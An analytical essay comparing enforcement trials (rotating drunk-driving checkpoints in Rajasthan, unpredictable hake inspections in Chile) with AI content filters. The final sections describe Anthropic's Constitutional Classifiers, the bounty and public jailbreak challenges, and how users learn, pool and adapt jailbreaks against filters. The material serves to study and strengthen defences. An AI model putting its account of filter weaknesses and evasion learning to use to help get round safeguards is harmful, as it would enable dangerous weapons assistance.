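Checkpoints ran from 7 to 10 pm. Officers stopped about 13% of passing vehicles and used a breathalyser if the driver seemed drunk. They impounded drunk drivers' vehicles, and the drivers usually had to pay a fine of 2,000 rupees (about $50 at the time). Such checks had been extremely rare before the trial and remained so at the control stations, where surveyors saw police running a checkpoint on only seven of 925 nights. The trial therefore measures the effect of introducing checkpoints where there was almost no enforcement, and extra checkpoints might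 achieve less where drivers are already used to them.

Police also skipped many assigned checkpoints. Surveyors visited 1,565 and found 980 (63%) took place. At some stations, reserve officers from the Police Lines, an unpopular posting, ran the checkpoints. These officers had GPS trackers in their vehicles and a chance of a transfer if they did well, and they were 28 percentage points more likely to hold a checkpoint. Fixed and rotating stations skipped checkpoints at similar rates, so the comparison between them is fair.

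### Accidents and deaths

Control stations averaged about one night-time accident a month and one night-time death every two months. Across all treated stations, night-time accidents fell by 17% and night-time deaths by 25% during the campaign and the 90 days after it.

The paper's abstract attributes these two figures to rotating checkpoints alone, but its tables show that they cover fixed and rotating stations combined. The same mismatch already appears in a draft by Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2013), whose abstract gives 17% and 25% for rotating sites while its introduction gives them for the whole programme. J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary by the research network that worked with the police, assigns the figures correctly.

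The estimates for rotating stations are higher, and they changed between versions of the paper. The table compares the 2024 version with an earlier one by the same team, Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston (2019).

| Stations | Fall in night accidents, 2019 version | Fall in night accidents, 2024 version | Fall in night deaths, 2019 version | Fall in night deaths, 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All treated | 17% | 17% | 25% | 25% |
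| Fixed | 5% | 8% | 18% | 22% |
| Rotating | 29% | 35% | 30% | 36% |

The 2019 figures for fixed and rotating checkpoints, weighted by the number of stations, average roughly 17% and 24%, which confirms that the abstract quotes the combined result. The 2024 figures for the two groups are higher because that version estimates the effect of the Police Lines teams separately, so its 35% and 36% refer to stations where ordinary officers ran the checkpoints. A better summary for rotating stations with either kind of team is 30%.

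The difference between fixed and rotating checkpoints was statistically significant for accidents (p = 0.013) but not for deaths (p = 0.487). The 36% fall in deaths at rotating stations was itself just short of significance at the usual 5% level. Fixed checkpoints may also have had some effect, since the 95% confidence intervals for fixed stations are wide, ranging from about a 31% fall to a 15% rise for accidents and from a 55% fall to an 11% rise for deaths. The evidence that rotating checkpoints prevent more accidents than fixed ones is therefore fairly good, but it is unclear from this trial whether they save more lives.

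Some drivers may have moved their drinking to earlier in the day. Daytime accidents at rotating stations rose by about 6% in the 2024 version of the paper and nearly 10% in the 2019 version. If the 2024 estimates are right, extra daytime accidents cancelled about half of the reduction at night, but the daytime increase could easily be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues found no clear sign that accidents moved to neighbouring stations' areas. Total deaths, day and night, fell by 8% across all treated stations, but this was not statistically significant.

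The accident records don't show whether a driver was drunk, so night accidents stand in for drunk driving. They are a natural measure for evening checkpoints, but readers can't confirm that the researchers chose them in advance, because Banerjee (2017) publicly registered the trial more than five years after the last checkpoint.

### More checkpoints or more sites

Extra checkpoints seemed to help only where police rotated them. Night accidents at rotating stations fell by 30% with one checkpoint a week, 31% with two and 46% with three. At fixed stations, where the checkpoints stayed at a single site, the falls were 10%, 7% and 9%, none of them statistically significant. These groups are small, so the jump from 31% to 46% may be due to chance.

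Police in Queensland had already tried random scheduling on a much larger scale. In their Random Road Watch programme, they divided each police area into sectors and the week into blocks of time, then chose at random where and when to park a marked police car. *Evaluation of the Queensland Random Road Watch Program* (Newstead, Cameron and Leggett, 1999) estimated that the programme reduced crashes by 11% overall and fatal crashes outside Brisbane by 31%. The effect grew over time, and by the third year the estimated reductions were 33% for fatal crashes and 25% for those causing serious injury.

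That growth is encouraging, because drivers had three years to find a pattern and apparently didn't. However, the programme covered traffic enforcement in general, and the evaluation was not a randomised trial, so other changes over those years could have contributed to the fall in crashes.

### How drivers avoided the fixed sites

Surveyors at the Rajasthan checkpoints counted the drunk car drivers and motorcyclists that police caught, an average of 1.26 a night. At fixed sites, each additional checkpoint per week reduced the number caught by about 0.5 a night. The number also fell by about 0.1 a night with each week of the campaign. At rotating sites, neither the frequency of checkpoints nor the number of weeks elapsed made much difference.

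Police fatigue doesn't seem to explain why fewer people were caught at fixed sites with frequent checkpoints. Stations with three checkpoints a week skipped more of them and ran shorter ones, but this was true of rotating stations too, where the number of people caught per night didn't fall with frequency.

In a more careful comparison, Duflo and colleagues looked only at checkpoints on the best road. They compared fixed stations that held one checkpoint a week with rotating stations that held three, so both groups checked the best road about once a week. The catch still declined only at the fixed stations. Only drivers near the fixed stations had other roads they could safely use.

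Drivers soon began avoiding the fixed checkpoints. In the first two weeks, fixed sites caught more drunk drivers than rotating ones if police held one checkpoint a week, as we would expect because the fixed sites were at the best locations. If police held two or more a week, that advantage had already disappeared.

The steady number of drunk drivers caught at rotating sites is harder to explain, because police should have caught fewer if fewer people were driving drunk. Drunk driving may have dropped at the very start and then levelled off, leaving no downward trend for the surveyors to see.

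A final round of checkpoints supports this. In the week after the 2011 campaign, police were supposed to hold one checkpoint at the second-best site in every station's area, including the control stations. Police at rotating stations caught 63% fewer drunk drivers than police at control stations. Police at fixed stations, which had never checked that road, caught 32% fewer than police at control stations.

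The second result is surprising, since one might expect drivers avoiding the best road to move to the next one. It is also less certain, because the 32% average was not statistically significant and only 109 stations held the final checkpoint. The reduction at fixed stations seems to have been larger just after the campaign and to have faded within about 39 days. If drunk drivers did switch roads, they probably went to the third road or to smaller ones, but this is untested because police held no final checkpoint there.

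Many sober people avoided the checkpoints as well. Duflo and colleagues found about 28% fewer cars and motorcycles passing the sites in treated areas, although drunk drivers made up only 2% or 3% of traffic. Some of the missing drivers may have had no licence, and others may have wanted to avoid delay or harassment. A typical checkpoint also stopped 106 vehicles and caught about two drunk drivers, so about 104 stops were false positives.

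### What a driver learns from one checkpoint

To explain these patterns, Banerjee and colleagues built a model in which drivers learn about the police by driving. It is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to play several slot machines to find out which pays best. Each night, a person who might drink chooses between driving drunk on one of three roads and staying at home. The choice affects both that night's outcome and what the person knows the next day.

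The immediate value of driving drunk on a road is

d − πλC,

where d is the benefit of the trip, π is the driver's estimate of the chance that a crackdown is under way, λ is the chance of meeting a checkpoint on that road during a crackdown, and C is the cost of meeting one. This is close to the deterrence condition b > pF, with p split into two beliefs that the driver can revise separately. The model also counts the value of information, so a driver may try an unfamiliar road partly to see whether it is safe for future trips.

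At first, drivers don't suspect a crackdown, so π is zero. The first checkpoint they meet while driving drunk changes both beliefs, π and λ. The size of the change in λ depends on how firmly they held their original view of the road.

The researchers estimated that drivers expected a checkpoint on the second-best road on 11.9% of nights during a crackdown. Drivers held this belief as firmly as if they had already watched the road for 8.3 nights and seen 0.99 checkpoints. Meeting a checkpoint raises the tally to 1.99 checkpoints in 9.3 nights, so λ rises from 11.9% to 21%. If the driver already knew about the crackdown, a trip without a checkpoint would make the tally 0.99 in 9.3 nights, lowering λ to 11%.

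The driver also has to guess whether the crackdown will continue. The estimates imply that drivers believed a crackdown had a 20.7% chance of ending each night, so they would expect half of all crackdowns to end within about three nights. The night after meeting a checkpoint, the driver therefore puts π, the chance that the crackdown is still on, at 79%. Multiplying this by λ gives a 17% chance of meeting police on the same road.

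Suppose the driver takes that road again, drunk, and sees no police. The driver's estimate of λ drops to 19%. π also drops, to about 60%, because the clear trip is some evidence that the crackdown has ended, and because it could still end before the next night. The perceived risk is now 11%, a third lower than before. Stafford and Warr called this kind of experience punishment avoidance.

On the best and third-best roads, drivers apparently had almost no firm beliefs about how often police were there. A single checkpoint would convince them that police were there nearly every night, and one later trip without a checkpoint would lower their estimate to about 50%.

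This helps to explain the final round of checkpoints. A driver who meets police on the best road realises that a crackdown is under way and avoids the second-best road because police might be there too. The third road looks safer, with a checkpoint expected on only 6% of nights, and the driver can find out whether it is in a trip or two. Under rotation, the driver may well meet police there too.

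The researchers estimated the model's 12 main parameters by simulating 5,000 drivers for each of the 223 stations and looking for values that reproduced the real pattern of accidents and arrests. The match is only approximate, and the model understates the advantage of rotation. Simulated accidents fell by about 13% at fixed stations and 19% at rotating ones, while real accidents fell by 8% and 35%.

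Some parameters are also very uncertain. The estimated cost of meeting a checkpoint was about 12 times as large in the 2024 version as in the 2019 version, and its standard error was almost as large as the estimate. In the 2019 version, drivers held their beliefs about the second-best road as firmly as if they had watched it for 8,800 nights rather than eight. With a belief that firm, one checkpoint would hardly have changed λ. The example above shows how the learning works, but its numbers don't reliably measure what drivers in Rajasthan thought.

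### Long campaigns and short ones

Banerjee and colleagues then used the model to look for the best way to allocate 20 checkpoints over 120 days, varying the length of the campaign and the share of checkpoints on the best road.

| Drivers' beliefs about crackdowns | Does the campaign start with a public announcement? | Best length | Share on the best road | Fall in drunk driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
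| As estimated in Rajasthan | No | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
| As estimated in Rajasthan | Yes | 105 days | 40% | 72% |
| Correct on average | No | 20 days | 90% | 97% |
| Correct on average | Yes | More than 22 days | Anywhere from 5% to 95% | 100% |

Given what drivers actually believed, police would do best to hold eight checkpoints on the best road and 12 on the other two, spread over 100 days. Drivers expected a crackdown to be short and to miss the third road, so police would have to show them that it would last and cover that road too.

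If drivers already had an accurate idea of how long crackdowns last and how often police check each road, the best plan would be a checkpoint every night for 20 days, with 18 of them on the best road. Most drunk drivers use that road, so checking it often is the quickest way to let them know that a crackdown has begun. The other two checkpoints keep drunk drivers from using the remaining roads without any risk of being caught.

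These percentages assume that police hold every checkpoint. When the researchers allowed for skipped ones, the predicted reduction in drunk driving under the first plan dropped from 67% to 60%. For well-informed drivers without an announcement, the best campaign became 37 days long, with a predicted reduction of 90%. The 2019 version also favoured a long, spread-out campaign for the drivers in the trial and a short, concentrated one for well-informed drivers, but it predicted a reduction of only 36% for the long campaign, so the general advice is more trustworthy than the size of the effect.

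The 97% figure looks particularly fragile. It covers 120 days, although police would be on the road for only the first 20. In the model, even well-informed drivers don't know when a crackdown has ended, and think it has a 5% chance of ending each night. A driver who met a checkpoint and then stayed at home for 100 nights would still think there was a 0.6% chance that the crackdown was continuing. In the estimates, drivers are so averse to meeting police that even this chance would keep nearly all of them from driving drunk. In practice, some would probably go back to driving drunk much sooner, and they could tell others that the police had gone.

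### Did drivers warn one another?

The model assumes that people learn about checkpoints only from their own drunk trips, not from friends or from noticing one while driving sober. Banerjee and colleagues tested this assumption by looking at accidents on the nights immediately after a checkpoint.

Suppose each potential drunk driver drives drunk on one night in ten, and every drunk driver on the road tonight sees the checkpoint. If they tell nobody, only a tenth of the people who would drive drunk tomorrow will know about it, so accidents should barely change. If the news reaches everyone overnight, drunk driving should drop sharply tomorrow. The researchers found no significant drop in accidents or deaths one, two or three nights after a checkpoint, at either fixed or rotating stations.

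The test could easily have missed such an effect. For rotating checkpoints, the 95% confidence interval for accidents the following night runs from a fall of about 34% to a rise of 26%. The test also measures only the dip after each checkpoint, beyond the general improvement during the campaign. If news of the crackdown spread in the first week and people remembered it, accidents would drop once and stay down, without a new dip each time. The researchers say they "cannot fully rule out" other forms of learning.

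Drivers began avoiding the checkpoints quickly, which is a further reason for doubt. At control stations, about 940 vehicles passed the best site on an ordinary evening, and only around 20 of their drivers would have been drunk. The rest could have seen a checkpoint and mentioned it to others. The model fits such fast learning only if drivers had almost no firm beliefs about the best road and changed their minds after one encounter. Drivers with firmer beliefs could have behaved the same way if they had heard about the police from several neighbours.

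Still, the trial offers no evidence of organised sharing, and the researchers didn't give some drivers more information than others, so its results are mainly about people who try to predict the police from past experience. Rotation works well against them because even a driver who remembers every past checkpoint can't tell which of three roads the police will choose tonight. The drivers in Queensland who share locations online don't need to predict where the police will be once another member has seen them.

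## Predictable and unpredictable fish inspections in Chile

A trial in Chile's street markets recorded how people learned to get through an inspection, much as drivers in Rajasthan learned where the police would be. Chile bans catching and selling Pacific hake, a cheap and popular fish, every September, when it breeds. In September 2015, Sernapesca, the national fisheries service, sent inspectors to markets on different schedules. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, estimated that unpredictable inspections reduced illegal sales about three times as much as predictable ones.

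From each inspection, sellers learned that breaking the ban could cost them money, but also where inspectors looked and which excuses they accepted. Similarly, when a chatbot refuses a request, the user learns that there is a filter and that this wording doesn't get past it.

### How the trial worked

Sernapesca had little control over the fishermen, who work at night from hundreds of scattered villages and land roughly four times their legal quota of hake. It inspected the fish sellers instead. Most hake reaches the public through outdoor markets, and groups of sellers, called circuits, move together between several markets in a fixed weekly pattern. The trial covered 106 circuits with 280 markets in central Chile, outside Santiago.

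The researchers randomly chose 83 circuits for inspections. Of these, 39 had a predictable schedule, such as every Tuesday at 10 am, and 44 had visits on days that changed from week to week. The researchers planned two visits a week for 34 circuits and one for the other 49. A seller caught with illegal hake lost the fish and had to pay a US$200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. Some areas also had a campaign asking customers not to buy hake. The comparison group, with neither inspections nor the campaign, had only nine circuits.

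The inspectors didn't know about the study. To measure illegal sales, the researchers sent 29 mystery shoppers, mostly women in their forties, like the typical customer. The shoppers, who didn't know which circuits had inspections, made about 900 visits to stalls and asked for hake even if none was on display. Asking how much hake a stall had would have aroused suspicion, so the trial measures how many stalls sold hake but not how much they sold.

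### Fewer stalls sold hake

Before the inspections started, about 43% of sellers in comparison markets were selling hake. The share selling it fresh and in plain view then fell by 21 percentage points in those markets, which had no inspections. In circuits with inspections but no campaign, it fell by 17.8 points more. Including hake that sellers hid or passed off as frozen reduces this extra fall to 13.0 points, which is not statistically significant. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from sellers hiding or disguising their hake.

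The table gives the estimates for hake in any form, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors. A negative number in an interval means sales could have risen. The inspection rows combine circuits with and without the campaign.

| Treatment | Extra fall in stalls selling hake (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval | Cost per hake saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable inspections | 19.2 | 1 to 38 | $4.51 |
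| Predictable inspections | 6.0 | −10 to 22 | $13.11 |
| One inspection a week | 16.2 | −1 to 34 | $4.13 |
| Two inspections a week | 7.0 | −12 to 26 | $17.79 |
| Consumer campaign only | 13.1 | −1 to 28 | $4.98 |

The difference between unpredictable and predictable inspections was statistically significant (p = 0.036), but the difference between one and two inspections a week was not (p = 0.28). The trial therefore can't establish the claim in J-PAL's *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile* that enforcement worked better when it was less frequent.

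The result for frequency also depends on how the researchers counted closed stalls. Some sellers in inspected markets shut their stalls, and the main estimates leave these out. When they counted a missing stall as one that sold no hake, the gap between one and two weekly inspections shrank from 9.2 points to 5.6, but the advantage of unpredictable inspections stayed about the same.

Inspectors logged fewer visits than scheduled. Over the month, they logged an average of 4.1 on circuits due for two visits a week and 1.4 on circuits due for one. More than a third of the circuits due for one had no logged visits, though inspectors may have failed to log some. A seller who sees one inspection in a month can't tell whether it belongs to a regular schedule, so the benefit of unpredictability probably came mostly from the circuits with more visits. Among these, inspectors logged an average of 5.0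 visits on unpredictable circuits and 3.5 on predictable ones. The extra visits explain part of the advantage of unpredictability if they reduce sales, but if they backfire, as Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak suspect, the true advantage is larger than it looks.

Sellers who faced a predictable inspection schedule could keep selling on days without inspections. In the first half of the month, sellers were about 25 percentage points less likely to have hake on weekdays that inspectors never visited than on weekdays they did visit. In the second half, this gap narrowed by 19 points, which is consistent with sellers moving their hake to safer days. But inspectors chose which markets to visit within a circuit, and they seem to have gone where hake was on sale, so some of the narrowing could have happened even if sellers had not changed their selling days.

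Counting stalls may understate the inspections' effect, because a seller who keeps hake out of sight presumably sells less of it. Fishermen who supplied inspected markets were 24 percentage points more likely than others to say they had earned less than in the previous September. This suggests the inspections reduced the trade itself, although the fishermen were recalling their income almost a year later.

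### Hidden hake and "frozen" hake

The mystery shoppers saw two main ways of avoiding a fine. Some sellers kept hake in a cooler behind their price board and brought it out when a customer asked. Others put fresh hake on ice and said they had caught or bought it in August, before the ban. The ban also covered frozen hake, but inspectors were much less likely to fine sellers who said this.

Many sellers admitted to the shoppers that their "frozen" fish was fresh. Stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to offer "frozen" fish. These offers also became more common late in the month, when fish from August would have been hardest to keep. The researchers hadn't expected this tactic and learned of it from the shoppers' notes.

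Both tactics spread as inspections continued. Few sellers used them in the first week, but by the end of September nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas hid it or called it frozen. After a fourth inspection, almost every stall still selling hake used one of the two tactics. Across all stalls in inspected circuits, including those that had stopped selling hake, 7.2% sold "frozen" hake and 3.2% sold hidden hake.

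Sernapesca could have made the more popular tactic useless by telling inspectors to fine anyone selling hake, frozen or not. That might have done as much as a better schedule, but the trial didn't test it.

The shoppers found no hidden or "frozen" hake in uninspected markets more than 10 km from any inspected circuit. In uninspected markets within 10 km of one, about 4% of sellers used one of the tactics. Sellers there may have heard about the inspections and the ways around them from nearby colleagues. However, inspectors mistakenly visited five of the 23 circuits that were supposed to have no inspections, so some of these sellers may have learned from being inspected themselves.

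Inspectors missed a lot of illegal hake. They recorded it at 11% of the stalls they checked, while the shoppers could buy it at 26% of the stalls they visited in September. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak describe the difference as threefold, but these figures give a ratio of about 2.4. Successful evasion explains only part of the gap. The shoppers' figure includes the first week, before most inspections, and inspectors may have seen "frozen" hake without recording it as illegal.

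### How an inspection can increase evasion

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak built a model in which sellers learn two things from inspections. Let v be the benefit of selling hake for a day, Ω the fine and c the cost of hiding the fish. The seller believes that an inspection will happen with probability q, and g is the chance of escaping the fine if it does. The seller compares three expected payoffs:

- Selling openly brings v − qΩ.
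- Selling hidden hake brings v − q(1 − g)Ω − c.
- Not selling brings zero.

The first line is the deterrence condition, b > pF, written with different symbols. The second line adds a skill that sellers can acquire. Each inspection raises q, which discourages selling, but it also raises g, which makes hidden sales safer.

Suppose v is 1, Ω is 18 and c is 0.1. A seller who doesn't know how to hide hake stops selling once q exceeds 1/18, or 5.6%. Once g reaches 0.7, selling hidden hake is profitable until q reaches 0.9/5.4, or 16.7%. Deterring this seller then requires a perceived chance of inspection three times as high.

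The speed at which q rises helps explain how frequent inspections can backfire. In one of the paper's simulations, sellers start with an estimate of 5%, held as firmly as if they had seen two inspections in 40 market days. After Y inspections in n further days, q is (2 + Y)/(40 + n).

Suppose one seller is inspected on 35% of days and another on 15%, and it takes seven inspections to learn how to hide hake well enough for g to be 0.7. After 20 days, the first seller has seen seven inspections. Their q is 9/60, or 15%, which is below 16.7%, so they sell from the cooler. The second seller has seen only three and hasn't learned to hide anything. Their q is 5/60, or 8.3%, which is above 5.6%, so they don't sell.

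With more time, the result reverses. The first seller's q keeps rising towards the true rate of 35% and passes 16.7% after about 26 days, at which point even hidden sales stop being worthwhile. The second seller sees a seventh inspection around day 47 and can then hide hake just as well. Because inspectors come on only 15% of days, this seller's q should settle below 16.7%, and the hidden sales continue. The September ban ends long before day 47, but a seller who remembers what they learned could reach that point in a later year.

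The paper's simulations, in which v varies between sellers, show the same pattern. Frequent inspections did worse between about periods 12 and 24 and better as sellers approached their long-run behaviour. In the real markets, the two frequencies had similar effects at first, but by the end of the month sellers inspected more often were selling more hake. That matches the prediction, though the researchers did not specify their tests of the learning model in advance, and the trial was too short to show the predicted reversal.

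In *Slippery Fish*, an earlier version of the paper, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2019) credit the idea that inspections teach evasion to earlier theory by the economist Deniz Okat. Okat argued that people learn the weaknesses of an audit method by facing it repeatedly. On this view, an authority might do better to hold back some audits even if they cost nothing.

The model assumes that sellers learn only from their own inspections. If ten sellers in different markets shared what they saw, and inspectors visited each on 15% of days, the group would see seven inspections in about five days, an average of less than one per member. A group that shared only its hiding methods would raise g quickly without raising q much, which is the worst combination for inspectors. If members also reported every visit, q would rise too, and some might stop selling.

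### When inspectors are too few to cover every market

In the model, spreading inspections evenly is sometimes worse than concentrating them. Suppose sellers alternate between two markets and have already learned to hide hake, so deterring sales in each market takes inspections on at least 16.7% of days. If inspectors can manage a combined rate of 40%, they can split it equally and deter sales in both. If they can manage only 20%, an equal split gives each market 10%, and hidden sales continue in both. Sending all the inspectors to one market would stop sales there but leave the other uninspected.

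This applies in the long run, when sellers know how often inspectors visit each market. Within a single month, unpredictable inspections usually did better in the simulations because sellers needed time to learn which market was safe. An authority with few inspectors and a permanent rule might still prefer to concentrate on its worst markets, even if everyone knows which they are.

### Asking customers not to buy

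Sernapesca's other approach was to reduce demand, which is v in the model. It sent letters to 20,400 addresses in 102 neighbourhoods, of which at least 13,000 arrived. It also distributed 80,000 flyers and 3,000 posters. The campaign told people about the September ban, and the letters explained that overfishing had brought hake to a critical level.

The campaign reduced the share of stalls selling hake by about 13 percentage points, two-thirds of the estimated reduction from unpredictable inspections. Shoppers saw no hiding or "freezing" where the campaign ran without inspections. Sellers had no reason to hide hake from their own customers, so they had nothing to learn from the campaign. Adding the campaign to inspections made no clear difference.

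Customers in comparison areas reported buying hake an average of 0.49 times during the month, and the campaign reduced this by 0.275. J-PAL's summary wrongly presents these figures as percentages of people. The reduction may be exaggerated, since people who have just read a letter asking them not to buy hake may be reluctant to admit that they did.

The campaign cost $4.98 per hake saved, compared with $6.05 for inspections as a whole and $4.51 for unpredictable ones. These differences are too small to rank the methods, given how uncertain the estimated effects are. The calculation also assumes that every stall that stopped selling hake would otherwise have had 25 fish.

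Sernapesca repeated the campaign in 2016 and extended it to other species. According to J-PAL's *Information and enforcement to reduce overfishing*, the agency also made inspections less predictable and directed them at the markets with the worst compliance. A Sernapesca official told J-PAL that the agency chose these markets using data from the trial. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak write that they never shared the identities of sellers or markets, so the official may have meant the inspectors' own records.

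Sernapesca still runs these campaigns, and in 2026 it launched one for the August ban on southern hake, a related species, according to CNN Chile's *Sernapesca lanzó campaña por el inicio de la veda de la merluza* (2026). The agency also still carries out inspections. By late August 2024 it had made 4,554 checks for common hake that year, seized 16 tonnes of fish and issued 42 citations, according to La Región Hoy's *Sernapesca lanzó veda de la merluza común y llama a la comunidad* (2024).

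One citation per 108 checks could mean that most people obeyed the law or that inspectors missed most offences. *Improving detectability of illegal fishing activities across supply chains* (2025) supports the second explanation, estimating the overall detection rate in Chile at 7%. The rate was higher at processors and restaurants, although inspectors focused on them less.

The hake population has not recovered. El Ciudadano's *Common Hake Remains Overfished in Chile* reports that 2026 would be the species' 13th consecutive year as overfished, and that the government's scientific advisers recommended gradually lengthening the ban. The lack of recovery is weak evidence about whether the campaign works, because a one-month ban can't make up for fishermen who exceed their quotas all year.

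### Inspections and filters

A filter checks every request, so q is 1 and there is no schedule to learn. In the example, that would deter even a seller who could hide hake 70% of the time, because the expected fine would be 5.4 and the benefit only 1. But Ω is close to zero for a chatbot user, who therefore has little reason not to try again, even if g is tiny.

An AI user also learns much faster than a fish seller. At two inspections a week, a seller needs three and a half weeks to see seven inspections. Someone who sends a prompt every minute can see how the filter responds seven times in seven minutes, and thousands of people can pool what they learn on a forum. Sernapesca could slow sellers' learning by inspecting less often, but a developer that switched its filter off for some requests would let forbidden answers through.

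A developer can instead limit how much a user learns from each account, for example by suspending it after several blocked requests. It can also review accounts later and ban some without revealing which request gave them away. These reviews are more like Sernapesca's inspections because they happen occasionally and carry a penalty. The case for unpredictable timing therefore applies to them more directly. They still can't hide from users that a request worked, since users see the forbidden answer immediately.

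Chilean inspectors followed their usual procedure all month, so in the model g could only rise. A developer can make g fall again by retraining its filter on new jailbreaks. If the seller in the example lost the ability to hide hake, a 5.6% chance of inspection would again be enough to deter them. Similarly, when retraining blocks a jailbreak, someone has to search for a new one. How much this helps depends on whether the developer can find and patch jailbreaks faster than users can replace them.

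The AI equivalent of a mystery shopper is a tester who tries to get past a filter without its operators knowing which requests are tests. Sernapesca's logbooks recorded only what inspectors found, just as a count of blocked requests includes only what the filter caught. The mystery shoppers' purchases showed how many stalls were still selling hake and how sellers avoided getting caught.

Reducing demand is harder for AI developers to copy. Hake buyers could switch to pomfret, another common fish, and many had probably never thought much about the ban. A poster campaign is unlikely to change the mind of someone who wants help with a serious crime. Some people who look for jailbreaks are easier to satisfy, such as a novelist whose gory scene a chatbot refused to write. A developer can remove their reason for searching by blocking fewer harmless requests.

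## Anthropic's filters and the public challenge to break them

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get past a filter on its chatbot Claude. Anthropic had a record of every attempt, including the ones that worked, whereas Chile's fisheries service needed mystery shoppers to find out what its inspectors had missed. The filter used a design called Constitutional Classifiers, which the company has since replaced with a version that costs much less to run.

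### From written rules to a filter

These filters are narrow and mainly cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers start with a "constitution", a plain-English list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, while help with purifying restricted chemicals is blocked. Sharma and colleagues found the list of permitted topics essential for keeping the filters from refusing too much.

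A language model that has not been trained to refuse then writes requests and replies for every category. Other models translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and invent new attacks. The developers add harmless material collected from contractors and train the filters to tell harmful material from harmless. They can cover a new danger by editing the list and generating new examples, without waiting for anyone to misuse the model.

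After each word fragment of a reply, the output filter estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If this probability ever crosses a threshold, the reply stops. Because the highest probability so far determines whether the reply stops, the researchers trained the filter to get that maximum right. Training on the maximum alone is unstable, so they started by training on the probability after each fragment and shifted gradually to the maximum.

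A single stray high score can cut off a harmless reply. To make this less likely, the developers averaged scores over 16 consecutive fragments when training the later design.

### The prototype

Anthropic first tested a prototype privately, through the bug bounty company HackerOne. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 of those invited actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half as much harmful detail as an unguarded model's answer. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports.

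No report answered all ten questions by that standard, and only nine reports answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, the most successful participant answered six questions across all their reports combined.

A group that shared everything would have done better than any of its members. At least four reports answered even the hardest question to the half-detail standard, so together the participants had answers to all ten questions. This combined result is the relevant one for a forum whose members trade jailbreaks, but Sharma and colleagues combined only each person's reports, not the whole group's. They also think many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because participants had learned how to win points from the automated grader.

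The prototype was also unusable, since it would have refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. An improved version raised computing costs by 23.7% but added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. That increase, about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant. The researchers tested 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, of which 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% against Claude with the improved filters.

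Most of the protection came from the filters. On a sample of requests from the bounty, attacks succeeded 16% of the time against a model without refusal training and 14% against one with it. Adding the input filter reduced the rate to 2%, and adding the output filter as well reduced it to 0.5%. These figures are for the prototype, which the participants were trying to beat. A version built with the improved methods did even better on the same requests, but nobody had written them to get past that version, and computer-generated prompts don't adapt to a defence as people do.

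### A week of public attempts

The public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. It also gives 339 as the number who passed the first question, so the count of participants may leave out people who tried that question and failed.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants, one of them a team of two, did so on the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one that needed substantial changes for some questions. The other two used methods that were not universal.

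Anthropic had added prizes on the third day of $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. It paid both, gave the other two winners $25,000 between them, and published the winners' names. The published figures don't show whether the successes came late because participants needed several days to learn the filter's weaknesses or because the money attracted more skilled people.

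In one respect the challenge was like a fixed speed camera with no fines. Everyone probed the same defence, which Anthropic deliberately left unchanged all week. Participants also got feedback from an automated grader on whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to find that out by following the instructions, which is slow and dangerous. Anthropic says that in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly set off the filters, and update the filters when it found a weakness.

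Those differences made the challenge easier than a real attack, but few people took part. The 229,000 members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak could have matched its 3,700 hours by spending one minute each, although they would have achieved much less that way than a few skilled people working for days. In a later campaign against the same generation of filters, testers found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer every question, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each.

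### The 2026 successor

One filter judges each reply together with the request. Testers found fewer serious flaws per attempt in it than in the original pair of filters, but it took 50% more computing power to run, so Perez and Sharma looked for a way to use it less often.

Anthropic's system works like a checkpoint where officers wave most cars through and test only a few. A simple program called a linear probe takes the numbers that Claude computes internally while writing a reply and combines them into a score. Claude already computes those numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. If the score is high, the exchange goes to a separate filter, and the system adds 55% of the probe's score to 45% of the filter's to make the final decision.

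In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. A false alarm from the probe usually leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the developers can set the probe to flag exchanges more readily.

| | Prototype | Improved first version (2025) | Successor (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals in ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 points more than without filters | 0.05% |
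| Extra computing cost | Too high for practical use | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Human testing | About 4,720 hours | About 3,700 hours (public challenge) | About 1,736 hours |
| Universal jailbreaks found | None | One | None |

Anthropic describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests. Perez and Sharma found a smaller improvement when they compared the new system with the original two-filter design rebuilt with newer training. The rebuilt version refused 0.073% of traffic, so the successor refuses about a third fewer requests. It also uses 96% less computation than the rebuilt version.

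The improvement in security is harder to establish. Perez and Sharma counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning jailbreaks that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The rebuilt original had 13 in 695,000 attempts, and the successor had one in 198,000. If both systems were equally secure, we would expect the successor to have about 3.7, and there would be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The difference could therefore be due to chance.

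The evidence is stronger if we combine the successor with two intermediate designs that also checked both sides of the conversation. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and a result that favourable would happen by chance less than one time in 20. However, the questions and rewards changed between campaigns, and these changes could explain part of the difference.

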